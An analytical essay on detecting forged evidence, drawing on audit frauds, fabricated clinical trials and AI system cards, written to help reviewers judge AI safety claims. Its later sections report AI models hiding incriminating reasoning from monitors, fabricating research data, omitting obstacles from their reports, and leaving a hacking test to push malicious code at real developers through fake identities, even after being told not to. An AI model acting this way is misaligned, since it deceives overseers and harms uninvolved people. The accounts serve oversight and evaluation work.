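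Even if nobody can tamper with an outsider's confirmation, it covers only what the outsider was asked. A bank can confirm a balance on a given day without knowing whether the company borrowed the money the day before. A recruiting firm's confirmation is limited in the same way. The outsider may also have its own interests. In June 2013 the CFTC sued Peregrine's bank, alleging that it had unlawfully used and held the customers' money. The allegation doesn't mean the bank would have misreported the balance, but a reviewer would want to know about it.

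The comparison with banking has a more serious limit. A bank can always confirm how much cash is in an account, but when a developer runs an evaluation with its own staff on its own computers, there may be no outsider who knows the result first-hand. A reviewer who arrives afterwards then has nobody independent to ask. Someone has to arrange an independent source before the test begins, for example by having an outsider run or watch it.

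### Paperwork for work that nobody did

Peregrine and Satyam deceived their auditors, whereas BF Borgers, a US accounting firm, faked its own audit records. Auditors record what they checked, and who reviewed it, in files called workpapers. The SEC (2024) found that BF Borgers's staff, at the owner's direction, had copied workpapers from earlier audits of the same clients and changed only the dates. The files regularly recorded planning meetings that never took place. They also falsely stated that the partner in charge and a second reviewer had approved the work.

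From January 2021 to June 2023, 369 of the firm's clients used its work in their public filings. At least 75% of those filings relied on audits or reviews that fell short of US standards. That figure includes poor supervision and missing reviews as well as copying, so the share of copied files could be lower. The firm and its owner agreed to pay a combined $14 million and accepted permanent bans on practicing before the SEC, without admitting or denying the findings.

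Changing a date takes seconds and avoids the hours that senior people would spend in a real planning meeting. The copy is also convincing when read alone, because it has the right client, headings and level of detail. Anyone who compared it with the previous year's file would have seen the problem quickly. A reviewer could also have asked the supposed participants in the invented meetings whether they took place. The SEC credits its own staff's investigation with shutting the firm down, after at least two and a half years of such filings.

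A more recent case may involve similar methods at a larger scale, although nobody has proved it. Delve sells software that helps companies obtain security reports, chiefly SOC 2 reports, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's security measures. Large customers often ask for a SOC 2 report before they buy software. In March 2026 an anonymous group of Delve's customers alleged in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that audit firms signed them without doing the checks.

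The group worked from a spreadsheet that had been publicly accessible and linked to hundreds of client reports, mostly drafts. Of the 494 SOC 2 reports it counted, 493 contained the same sentence about security software, and 492 contained the same ungrammatical sentence. The count included 259 reports of the more demanding type, which covers how well security measures worked over a period of months. DeepDelver says all 259 gave identical test results. Every one recorded that the client had no security incidents, made no significant change in key staff and lost no customers during the period.

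Even if 95% of companies go through such a period without a significant staff change, the chance that 259 unrelated companies would all do so is about one in 600,000. The group also found drafts that already contained the auditor's conclusions while the spaces for the client's signature, description and network diagram were still empty. If that is right, each additional report took almost no work, because a script filled in a template.

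Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies all this. It says that Delve does not issue reports, and that independent, licensed auditors test the security measures and write the final opinions. It also says that customers can choose their own auditor, that Delve's pre-written documents are only starting points, and that shared wording is normal because clients adopt the same standard measures. This could reasonably explain a shared list of measures, and even a shared clumsy sentence, but it explains 259 identical sets of results less well, since results should depend on the client. DeepDelver reports that the final versions it compared matched the drafts apart from the signature, but it shows this for only a few companies.

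Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* notes speculation that the anonymous author has links to a competitor. Such links would matter for claims that rest on the group's word, such as its account of sales calls, but much less for the counts, which anyone with the leaked files can repeat.

The dispute has reached the courts, but there is no known finding against Delve. ComplianceHub describes a class action in a Texas federal court, amended on April 5, 2026, that names Delve as a defendant. The suit concerns a data breach at Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data. The breach came through software whose maker had obtained its security certificates through Delve. ComplianceHub stresses that the allegations are unproven and no defendant had been found liable. WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software, lists a second class action against Delve, filed in California on April 21, in its post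 *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. In late May, Chio's *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026) still described the allegations as denied and unproven.

### Signs of templated assurance

Accountants had begun to worry about mass-produced security reports before DeepDelver published anything. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*, from February 2026, describes software vendors that had built networks of accounting firms, often small ones, to do the examinations. Their marketing sometimes alluded to thousands of reports a year.

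In May the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, issued guidance to its peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other accounting firms' work. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, they should ask whether the timelines are reasonable and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures across different clients. One file is often not enough, so when the risk looks high, a reviewer may compare several, often about five, with one another and with the previous year's.

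Suppose that a firm copies some of its reports from one template, and that a reviewer needs at least two copies in a sample to notice. If the firm copies 75% of its reports, a random sample of five will contain at least two copies about 98% of the time. That falls to about 26% if the firm copies 20% of its reports, and to about 2% if it copies 5%. Comparing five files therefore reliably catches widespread copying but usually misses an occasional fake. The firm must not choose the files, because the sample has to be random.

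A developer may test each new model on the same benchmarks, so its system cards can honestly repeat the description of a benchmark. Identical results and accidents are much less likely in honest work. If the one dropout and two timed-out attempts that Reflection AI disclosed for Beam appeared again in the report on its next model, a reviewer should ask for the records of both evaluations.

Uniform text is also becoming less useful as a warning sign. A forger can now have a language model reword 494 reports overnight, so checking for shared sentences will mostly catch forgers who didn't bother to do that, and varied wording shouldn't count as evidence that the work was done. Research on fabricated clinical trials has shown that patterns in invented numbers are harder to remove.

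An implausible price or timetable is harder to disguise with better writing. DeepDelver says that Delve first quoted its company $15,000, then cut the price to $6,000 and added a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if everything else in the package had been free, $6,000 would have paid the specialists only $30 an hour. The group says its company got an automated scan instead of the test. A low price could also mean that a well-funded startup was selling at a loss to win customers, so the buyer would have learned more by asking who would work the 200 hours.

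The same arithmetic works on AI safety evidence when people supposedly did the work. If a report credits two experts with 200 hours of red-teaming over three days, each would have had to work more than 33 hours a day. The arithmetic works badly for automated tests, because a program can make thousands of attempts in an afternoon. A reviewer would need to know the computing time and cost of those tests.

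IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) suggests several checks that a company can make on its own security report. It can ask what the auditor sees and at what stage, whether the auditor designed the tests, how many clients the auditor takes on each year, and whether the auditor has business ties with the software vendor. It can also pick five to ten security measures at random and check that the evidence for each exists and is current. The random choice is probably the most useful part, because a forger who doesn't know which measures will be checked has to prepare evidence for all of them, while an honest company does hardly any extra work.

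### Who noticed and who kept quiet

Readers with a stake in the result did little to expose false claims. DeepDelver admits that its own company accepted pre-written policies it knew were inaccurate, then repeated the false claims in its answers to customers' security questionnaires. The company said nothing because it wanted the sales. Many of the customers didn't look at the report and only recorded that one existed.

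A few stricter customers asked to see the penetration-test report or the latest risk assessment, and DeepDelver's company had nothing it could honestly show them. It lost several deals while it tried to catch up. By the group's own account, then, some outsiders could test the summary without a leak, just by asking for one of the documents it referred to. Chio, who runs a company that assesses suppliers, argues that buyers should ask whether a supplier does what its report claims instead of whether it has a report. Asking for a document is an easy way to start, though a better-prepared forger would have had a fake one ready.

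For most readers, though, the first clear sign came from inside. In late December 2025, hundreds of Delve's clients received an email about the exposed spreadsheet. Satyam's chairman confessed, and Peregrine's owner confessed when a direct check was about to expose him. Outside investigators built the case only at BF Borgers, and a securities regulator can demand documents that a customer or a journalist cannot.

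WeMoral points out that no Delve employee came forward by name. It also reports that the founders called the source a malicious actor who had bought the service under false pretenses and taken internal data. WeMoral has a commercial reason to emphasize this, but the concern is sensible. Whether or not the accusation is true, employees elsewhere will have noticed it. A reviewer of AI evidence should ask whether the people who ran the tests may talk to outsiders without the developer's permission. Brundage's proposed rewards for exposing false safety claims would help most where such people exist and are afraid to speak.

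### The frauds that nobody caught

All of these cases were discovered, which seriously limits what we can learn from them. The best forgers may never have been caught, so the known frauds could come only from people who were clumsy or unlucky.

In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. They compared how many frauds surfaced among former clients of Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that collapsed in 2002, with how many surfaced among other companies. The former clients had all come under extra scrutiny, including those nobody had suspected.

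This weakens some lessons more than others, and the warning signs most of all. Careless forgers leave repeated typing errors and absurd prices, so a report without them may be honest or may come from a more careful forger. The finding that paperwork is easy to forge holds up better, since an unknown forger with more skill would only make it look easier. Luck doesn't easily explain how long Peregrine's fraud lasted either. If auditors had a one-in-three chance of catching such a fraud each year, only about one in 3,000 would survive for 20 years. If the chance were one in 20, more than a third would. Peregrine is famous partly because its fraud lasted so long, so this one case can't establish the yearly chance of detection, but it fits much better with weak checks than with strong ones.

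The argument for independent channels depends least on which frauds came to light, because it rests on the fact that a forger would have to corrupt an outsider instead of printing a document. Some forgers have probably managed even that, with a helper inside the bank, and nobody knows how many. The Arthur Andersen study suggests that we could find out more by applying the same close check to everyone in a group, whether or not anything looks wrong. Where that would be too expensive, a reviewer can choose developers and claims at random for direct confirmation. The results would also give a first estimate of how often evidence that had passed review was false.

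## Raw records against summaries: lessons from fabricated clinical trials

*False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) examines 526 randomized controlled trials, fairly close to all those submitted to the medical journal *Anaesthesia* between 2017 and 2020. Such trials assign patients to treatments by chance and compare the results. For 373 of them, Carlisle, an editor at the journal, had only the paper, its supporting documents and the authors' earlier work. For the other 153 he also had individual patient data, a spreadsheet with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement.

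| | Trials | False data | "Zombie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With individual patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without it | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

He counted data as false if they included material copied from published work, repeated blocks of numbers, impossible values or wrong calculations. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought it was fatally flawed, meaning that a journal would have retracted it if the flaws had been found after publication.

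A typical paper gave about ten averages to describe its patients at the start of the trial, while the median spreadsheet had more than 4,500 cells. Carlisle could rarely tell whether any single number was false, but he could find patterns that real patients would not produce, and a spreadsheet can contain many more of these than a short list of averages.

He also ran a statistical check on the summaries, calculating how likely the reported differences between the groups would be if the patients had really been assigned at random. Only 12 of the 73 trials with false data fell below his 1% threshold, as did 13 of the other 453. Passing the check therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 0.86 for false data, so a pass was only weak evidence against false data.

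### How far to trust the 44%

Until March 2019, Carlisle asked for data when something looked wrong, such as an incredible result or an author with a history of false data. After that, the journal routinely asked for data from trials submitted from the seven countries that submitted the most papers. Because the 153 trials weren't chosen at random, 44% is not an estimate for clinical trials in general, and the way they were chosen may explain part of the gap between 44% and 2%.

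Comparing all the trials before and after the change avoids some of this problem. He found false data in 12 of 314 trials (4%) before and 61 of 212 (29%) after. He may have become more skilled or more suspicious over time, but in his statistical analysis the date made almost no difference once he accounted for whether he had the spreadsheet.

Suspicion was also a poor guide to which trials contained false data. When he asked for a spreadsheet because something looked wrong, 8 of 16 contained false data. Under the later policy, 59 of 137 (43%) did. Sixteen is a small sample, but a reviewer who asks for raw records only when a summary looks odd will probably miss most of the problems.

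A bigger weakness is that Carlisle made all the judgments himself, knowing who the authors were and where they worked. He writes that he was less inclined to believe a trial if its authors had already submitted a zombie, and that he may have been biased against certain countries. A second assessor who didn't know the authors' names would have made the figures more convincing.

He also missed fakes. He did not notice the repeated sequences in one spreadsheet until the paper's fourth revision, and the authors then explained that an uncredited medical student had made the data up. He edited another trial through five revisions, and the journal published it before asking for the data. He found the copied blocks in that trial's spreadsheet only after sorting its 536 rows by age, height and weight. He spent more than 24 hours on that spreadsheet.

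False data don't prove that anyone meant to deceive. The journal published two of the trials after their authors corrected what the editors took to be honest and fairly minor errors. Carlisle used "zombie" for incompetence as well as lying. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026) go further than he did in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, describing the 26% as trials with fabricated data.

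Sometimes asking for the records is enough to settle the matter. Carlisle recalls two COVID-19 papers whose authors retracted them because only one author could access the "confidential" patient data behind the results. Crone and Green (2025), in *Tools of the data detective*, describe the psychologist Dirk Smeesters, whose results fitted his hypotheses too closely. When a committee wanted to check his data, he said he had lost them when a home computer failed.

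### Why invented data look wrong

Copying is the quickest way to fill a spreadsheet. Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, fabricated data for 55 publications, and the young researchers who reported him had noticed large numbers of duplicated rows. *The value of statistical tools to detect data fabrication* (Hartgerink, Wicherts and van Assen, 2016) also shows a table from one of his retracted papers in which 15 of 32 cells are duplicates.

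People who make numbers up can also favor certain digits without noticing. One of Carlisle's zombie trials reported 32 patient counts as rates, such as 26 out of 100, and all 32 counts were even. If odd and even counts were equally likely and only 16 of the 32 were independent, the chance of this would still be about one in 65,000.

Forgers also make the groups in a trial too alike. Barnett (2023) explains in *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables* that forgers want the groups to look comparable so that the paper passes peer review, and then overdo it. Suppose a trial randomly assigns 100 patients to two groups of 50, and their ages have a standard deviation of 10 years. The groups' average ages will typically differ by a year or two, and the chance that they differ by less than 0.2 years is about 8%. The chance that five unrelated characteristics would all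 match that closely is about one in 300,000.

Real characteristics are often related, though, and some methods of randomization are designed to produce similar groups. Barnett ran an automated check on 2,245 published trials. Some of the tables it flagged had strikingly similar groups, but others had reporting errors or an unusual layout. He recommends the check for trials or authors already under suspicion, and warns that automated screening of every submission would be difficult.

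Relations between variables are harder to invent. Patients who stay in hospital longer usually get more therapy, but a forger who fills in one column at a time can get every average right and still miss that link. *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019) reports an experiment in which researchers had to invent data for a well-known psychology task. The experimenters compared 28 of these fakes with 21 genuine datasets. Checks on relations between variables, the spread of the data and the size of the effects worked fairly well to excellently. Checks on digits did no better than chance, so the even numbers in Carlisle's example may have been a lucky find.

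### The GRIM test

Some checks need only the published summary. The best known is GRIM, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", which works when every answer is a whole number. Suppose 20 people rate something from 1 to 5, and a paper reports an average of 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but a total of 69 gives an average of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so the reported average is impossible.

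With 20 people, an average can have only 20 of the 100 two-decimal endings. A forger who picks an ending at random will fail the test 80% of the time, and five averages picked this way will all pass only about once in 3,000 tries. With 50 people, half of the endings can occur. With 100 or more, all of them can occur, so the test is useless.

GRIM detects invented averages, but a forger who invents the individual answers and has a computer average them will always pass. Crone (2025), in *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, compared psychology papers retracted for fabrication or falsification with similar papers that had not been retracted. In the retracted papers 98.0% of the averages passed GRIM, against 98.5% in the others. An average from a retracted paper was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely to fail, although Crone had to estimate many of the group sizes.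 The retracted papers also had fewer errors in their reported statistical tests. They differed more in the size of the effects they claimed, with a median of 0.95 standard deviations against 0.57.

A related method, SPRITE, reconstructs datasets that could have produced a published average and spread. Crone and Green report that when its inventors applied it to a study of how many carrots young children ate, the results implied that some children had eaten at least 46. Results like this show that a paper is wrong, but either carelessness or fraud can produce them.

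### What preregistration fixed

Medical researchers are supposed to enter a trial in a public registry before they have results, stating what they will measure and how they will analyze it. This should make selective reporting harder, because readers can compare the plan with the paper.

Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, checked how well trial registration worked for 209 trials from the last year of Carlisle's study. Researchers had registered 195 of them (93%). The main outcome in the paper matched the registry for 79% of trials, and the secondary outcomes for 48%. Only 11 trials (5%) had a registered analysis plan detailed enough to compare with the paper. Without such a plan, researchers can try several analyses and report the one they like best. Some seem to have done so, because far fewer results fell just short of the usual threshold for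 statistical significance than just past it.

Registration did not help identify the worst trials. Of the 35 that would have deserved retraction, 33 (94%) were in a registry, compared with 93% of the rest. Filling in a registry entry takes about the same effort whether or not the patients exist. None of the 35 had an adequate analysis plan, but so few trials overall had one that this would happen by chance about one time in ten.

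Promises to share data were no better as a sign of a sound trial. Ten of the 35 worst trials (29%) came with a statement that their data were openly available or available on request, compared with 24 of the other 174 (14%). The numbers are small, but an offer that nobody has taken up is almost no evidence that the data are real. The journal had individual patient data for all 35.

Preregistration helps when the plan is specific and somebody checks it. Mo and colleagues describe COMPare, a project that checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their plans and found an average of 5.4 silently added outcomes per trial. Nobody could have counted these additions without the plans. An AI developer could likewise publish, before testing, which tests it will run, on which version of the model, and what result it would treat as dangerous. A dishonest developer could publish the same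 plan, but would then find it harder to drop a bad result quietly.

### Whether AI has made raw data cheap to forge

All of Carlisle's trials reached the journal before ChatGPT existed. The first widely noticed demonstration that it could help a forger appeared in *JAMA Ophthalmology* in November 2023. According to AIScholar's *ChatGPT generates fake data set to support scientific hypothesis* (2023), researchers used GPT-4 and a tool that runs computer code to invent a trial of two surgical procedures, with results that wrongly favored one of them. They wanted to show that this takes only minutes.

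The blog post *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?* lists seven flaws that its author found in that fake dataset with a quick script. For example, no values were missing, some patients' names didn't match their sex, and surgeons had supposedly done planned operations on weekends.

A forger can correct flaws like these once somebody has listed them. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o produce 12 datasets. They ran 304 forensic tests on them, and 103 (34%) found signs of fabrication. They then wrote detailed instructions for avoiding those signs and had GPT-4o produce 12 more datasets. Only 14 of 304 tests (5%) found signs of fabrication in the new datasets, and four of the 12 passed as authentic. If 90% of genuine datasets would also pass,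 which is only a guess, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 2.7 in favor of real data. That is much weaker evidence than a clean spreadsheet would have provided when forgers worked by hand.

Relations between variables can still reveal that data are fake. Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, gave three AI models the averages, ranges and spreads of data on 1,000 patients with hip fractures, and asked each for a matching dataset. Gemini 3.8 Flash reproduced the averages almost perfectly. But the correlation between length of stay and amount of rehabilitation was 0.73 in the real data, 0.84 in Gemini's version, 0.41 in GPT-5.6 Sol's and 0.02 in Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The researchers ran each model once and corrected nothing, so a determined forger would do better. A reviewer would also need genuine data on similar patients to know that 0.02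 is wrong.

Altering real data may be safer for a forger than inventing them. In *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI*, Frolov and Kravchenko (2026) had ChatGPT add a signal that would suggest a major discovery to a real but unremarkable physics measurement. In one version, the change affected only a strip a few pixels wide. They also had it imitate the background noise of a common laboratory instrument. Fake images can also be hard to detect. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* (2026) describes a survey in which 250 scientists tried to tell real microscope images from AI-generated ones, and experts were right only 40 to 51% of the time.

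Frolov and Kravchenko think that sharing much more data is the best defense for now. An experiment can leave thousands of files with timestamps, temperatures and instrument settings, and ChatGPT failed to keep its changes consistent when they asked it for long series. This barrier may not last, because they tested a consumer chat tool and expect such tools to improve. A forger could also have an AI system write one program that simulates the whole experiment and produces every file, so that the files agree without the AI having to keep track of them.

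Some researchers have concluded that forensic work is falling behind fabrication. *Scientific slop* (2026) argues that plausible data are now easy to generate, while checking them is slow and often requires the original files, instruments or samples. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), which proposes a way to detect AI-fabricated results tables, points out that GRIM and similar checks were not designed for papers written entirely by AI. They seem right that reviewers can no longer rely on forgers being clumsy. A record is still hard to fake if it has to match something outside the forger's control, such as a hospital's appointment system.

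AI can also fabricate data without being asked to. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) tested AI research agents on 33 tasks that they could not complete honestly. Removing explicit pressure to finish the task reduced undisclosed fabrication, but the agents still generated synthetic data. A developer that lets AI agents run its safety tests could therefore publish invented results without knowing it. It should check the raw records itself before showing them to a reviewer.

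### What carries over to AI safety evidence

A reviewer of AI safety evidence should routinely ask for raw records. For Reflection AI's influenza trial, these would include the 20 participants' plans, the specialist's marks on each of the 14 criteria, and the participants' full conversations with the models. Scores are easy to invent, but someone faking the records would need 20 plans that looked as if people with no scientific training had written them, and up to five hours of conversation behind each. AI could write all of this, but the details would have to agree with one another and with the recruiting firm's account.

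The records would be useful even if nobody had lied, because the conversations could show why so many participants scored zero. But reading them takes time. Carlisle spent 24 hours on one spreadsheet, so a reviewer with many records will have to read a random sample.

The statistical tests carry over less well. Checks on baseline tables work because chance determines how much randomized groups should differ, and checks on relations between variables need genuine data for comparison. Developers have published few complete records of safety tests, so reviewers often don't know what real ones look like. Signs of AI writing are no help with a transcript of an AI model, because a genuine one has them too. (Arithmetic like GRIM's does work on some test scores.)

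The biggest difference between clinical trials and AI safety tests is that researchers can seldom rerun a trial, while a reviewer with access to the model can often repeat an automated test in an afternoon. Rerunning a trial would take new patients, new ethical approval and often years of work, so the journal *Anaesthesia* had to ask universities to investigate suspicious trials instead. One institution had still not finished after more than a year.

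Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 20% of a large set of dangerous biology questions correctly, when the true figure is 50%. A reviewer picks 50 of the questions at random, runs them again, and doubts the report if the model gets 18 or more right. This catches the false report about 98% of the time and wrongly casts doubt on an honest one less than 1% of the time. No forensic test of a spreadsheet is nearly as accurate, and forging better records doesn't help the developer, because the reviewer doesn't rely on them.

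Some AI tests, like clinical trials, are hard to repeat. Repeating Reflection AI's trial would mean recruiting 20 new people, because the original participants would no longer be novices. Even an automated test has to be rerun on the same version of the model, and Momosaki and colleagues warn that companies keep updating commercial models under the same name. Rerunning a test also repeats its weaknesses, so a score that was low only because the model refused to answer will be low again.

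## Reading a model card or system card

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026) describes their plan, which was inspired by the labels on food and electronics. Every released model would come with a page or two on what it is and isn't for, how its makers tested it and where it is likely to fail. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's usefulness depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They also doubted that a standard format could soon stop developers from presenting results misleadingly.

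Some system cards are now more than a hundred times as long as the early ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is a web page with a change log and covers three models. Modern cards also contain many more measurements, but the developer still decides what to include.

### What studies of cards have found

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) studied Hugging Face as it stood in October 2022. Only 32,111 of its 74,970 models (42.8%) had a card, although those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. According to The AI Downside, only 17% of the cards had a section on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, so we can infer little about the large developers from these figures.

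*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a smaller study of the same platform, looked at 100 cards for many kinds of models. More than 90% covered evaluation metrics, but fewer than 20% gave any detail on interpretability, meaning how far people can understand what happens inside the model. The two studies' samples are too different to show that cards improved between them.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced a method for scoring large AI companies on 100 specific questions about transparency, such as whether a developer discloses the size of its model. Wan, Klyman and colleagues contacted 23 companies for the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and scored 13. They asked each company for a report, and gathered the information themselves for six of the 13, including Anthropic and xAI.

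The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36.

The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, and some of the steep drop in 2025 came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power it had used for training, but did not in 2025. Wan and colleagues also rewrote many of the questions and added new companies, so the 2024 and 2025 averages aren't fully comparable.

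Like the STREAM checklist, the index grades disclosure, not whether the statements are true or the tests are good. Part of the rise in 2024 came from companies stating that they used no human labor to create training data, a claim outsiders can hardly check.

Wan and colleagues found that companies test their main models extensively but often disclose too little about their methods for anyone else to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so this omission is weak evidence against any one company. An omission is stronger evidence when other companies disclose the same information. For 82 of the 100 questions in 2023, at least one company met the standard, so most of the missing information was not something every company had to keep secret.

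### Late, missing and mismatched cards

Even a good card can't inform decisions made before it is published. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. That April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told the news site TechCrunch that it would not publish one because the model was not a frontier model.

A three-week delay is weak evidence that the tests weren't done, because a developer may finish testing on time and be slow to write up the results. But the delay meant the first customers had to take those results on trust. OpenAI's reason for publishing no card may have been fair, but a developer shouldn't be the only judge of whether its own model needs one.

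Developers can also fail to publish reports on problems that arise after release. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. They argue that such a report would have helped researchers but was not in the company's public relations interest.

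A card can also contain material about the wrong model. Anthropic noted in the change log of its card for Claude Mythos Preview that some of the material had come from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. The error was small, but readers of the first version had no way to spot it.

The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 exists in at least two versions. Anthropic rates the overall alignment risk (roughly, the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions) as "low" in one and "very low" in the other, so anyone who quotes a risk rating should say which version it came from. The card also covers two products. Mythos 5, which is available only to a few trusted partners, lacks some of the safeguards on Fable 5, so a reassuring result for one may not apply to the other.

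### What each part would cost to fake

The contents of a card differ enormously in how hard they are to invent:

| Content | What a forger has to do | How an outsider could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of values | Write a paragraph | No practical way |
| List of testing processes | Copy the headings of another developer's card | Ask for a document that each process should have produced |
| Number of testers or hours | Type a number | Ask the firms that supplied the testers |
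| Exact test conditions and scores | Invent settings and a plausible score | Rerun the test |
| Comparison with earlier models on a fixed test | Invent a score that fits with published ones | Rerun the test on both models, and read the previous card |
| Specific finding that hurts the developer | Accept lost sales, a delay or closer scrutiny | Ask for the transcripts behind it |

The AI Downside gives counts of testers more credit than this section does. OpenAI said in the GPT-5 card that more than 400 outside experts had spent over 5,000 hours attacking the model, and the blog praises this as a specific claim that could embarrass OpenAI if it were wrong. But that averages about 12 hours each, and an expert who knows only about their own hours can't contradict the total. Nothing suggests that the figure is false, but a false one would be easy to publish and hard to catch. Even an accurate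 count shows little about how good the testing was.

Exact test conditions are easy to write down, but they make a false result risky to report because anyone with the questions and the model can repeat the test. A false score of 62% is much easier to disprove than a claim that the model "performed well". That risk mostly disappears if the developer keeps the questions secret.

A comparison with earlier models makes a card harder to fake, because the older scores are often already public. It also makes selective reporting easier to spot, because a reader can compare two consecutive cards from one developer and list the tests missing from the newer one. The developer may have a good reason for dropping a test, such as every model now getting full marks, but should be able to explain it in a sentence.

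### Admissions that hurt the developer

People tend to believe an admission more readily than a boast because there is usually less reason to invent an admission. By that reasoning, the unflattering parts of a card are the most credible.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests its new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. A company that had never run the tests would have had little reason to invent a worse result, so this is fairly good evidence that OpenAI ran them and looked at the results. OpenAI could probably also have left the finding out without anyone noticing.

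But the fault is modest, and OpenAI reported at the same time that extra instructions in its coding tool greatly reduce it, so the admission probably did the company very little harm. Readers also can't tell from it whether some third test came out much worse.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The news site Transformer pointed out that the system card was more worrying, since it described a model that was much harder to monitor than earlier ones and could manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. The card's findings deserve more weight than the slogan, because OpenAI could have written the slogan about any model.

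The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises before its release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker slips malicious code into software that the target will install. In its own safety overview, OpenAI reported that Astra was much harder than GPT-5.6 Sol to talk out of its safeguards. Both findings can be true, but a buyer who read only about the improvement would have had the wrong impression.

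### The July 2026 testing incident

The second example is much more serious. AISI was testing how well AI agents could break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent acted against real people or organizations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

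In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI published this on August 4, a week after discovering it, and admitted several faults. It had deliberately left internet access open and had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. In some runs, its instructions misled the agent into treating the task as having no permitted solution. AISI also said it had been too slow to reconsider the risks of open internet access as models improved.

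Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on October 23, the same day as a further account from AISI (2026). Anthropic reported such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as calling the episode "a serious failure of alignment". Anthropic also noted that the faulty instructions had made the task very difficult, if not impossible, to solve within the rules.

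These admissions are more credible than most because each organisation admitted the part it had the most reason to play down. AISI acknowledged problems with its own set-up and Anthropic acknowledged problems with its model, though each could have blamed the other's part instead.

AISI also went well beyond a general expression of regret by running follow-up experiments. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers cut the record of the worst run off just before the model submitted the malicious code. They then edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue with simulated tools.

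With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample. When AISI added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Yet when AISI asked the model directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. These results are specific enough that another group with the transcripts could dispute them, and AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

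The two October accounts are still not independent evidence, because AISI and Anthropic shared transcripts and discussed their findings. The involvement of so many others is a stronger safeguard against fabrication. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules, and according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, OpenAI confirmed AISI's findings about its model.

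The incident can also be used to check a system card. Anthropic had rated the alignment risk of Mythos 5 as low or very low, depending on the copy. When it later assessed four similar incidents from its own testing, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. Those audits had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. The rating may still have been an honest summary of what the audits found, and Anthropic argues that such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use.

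### Small confessions and advertised dangers

A dishonest developer could admit a small fault to hide a large one. Suppose the admission costs it $1 million in lost sales but makes readers trust the rest of the card more, which raises the chance that a dangerous model passes review from 60% to 65%. If passing is worth $100 million, the admission brings an expected gain of $5 million at a cost of $1 million. Only a cost above $5 million would deter this developer.

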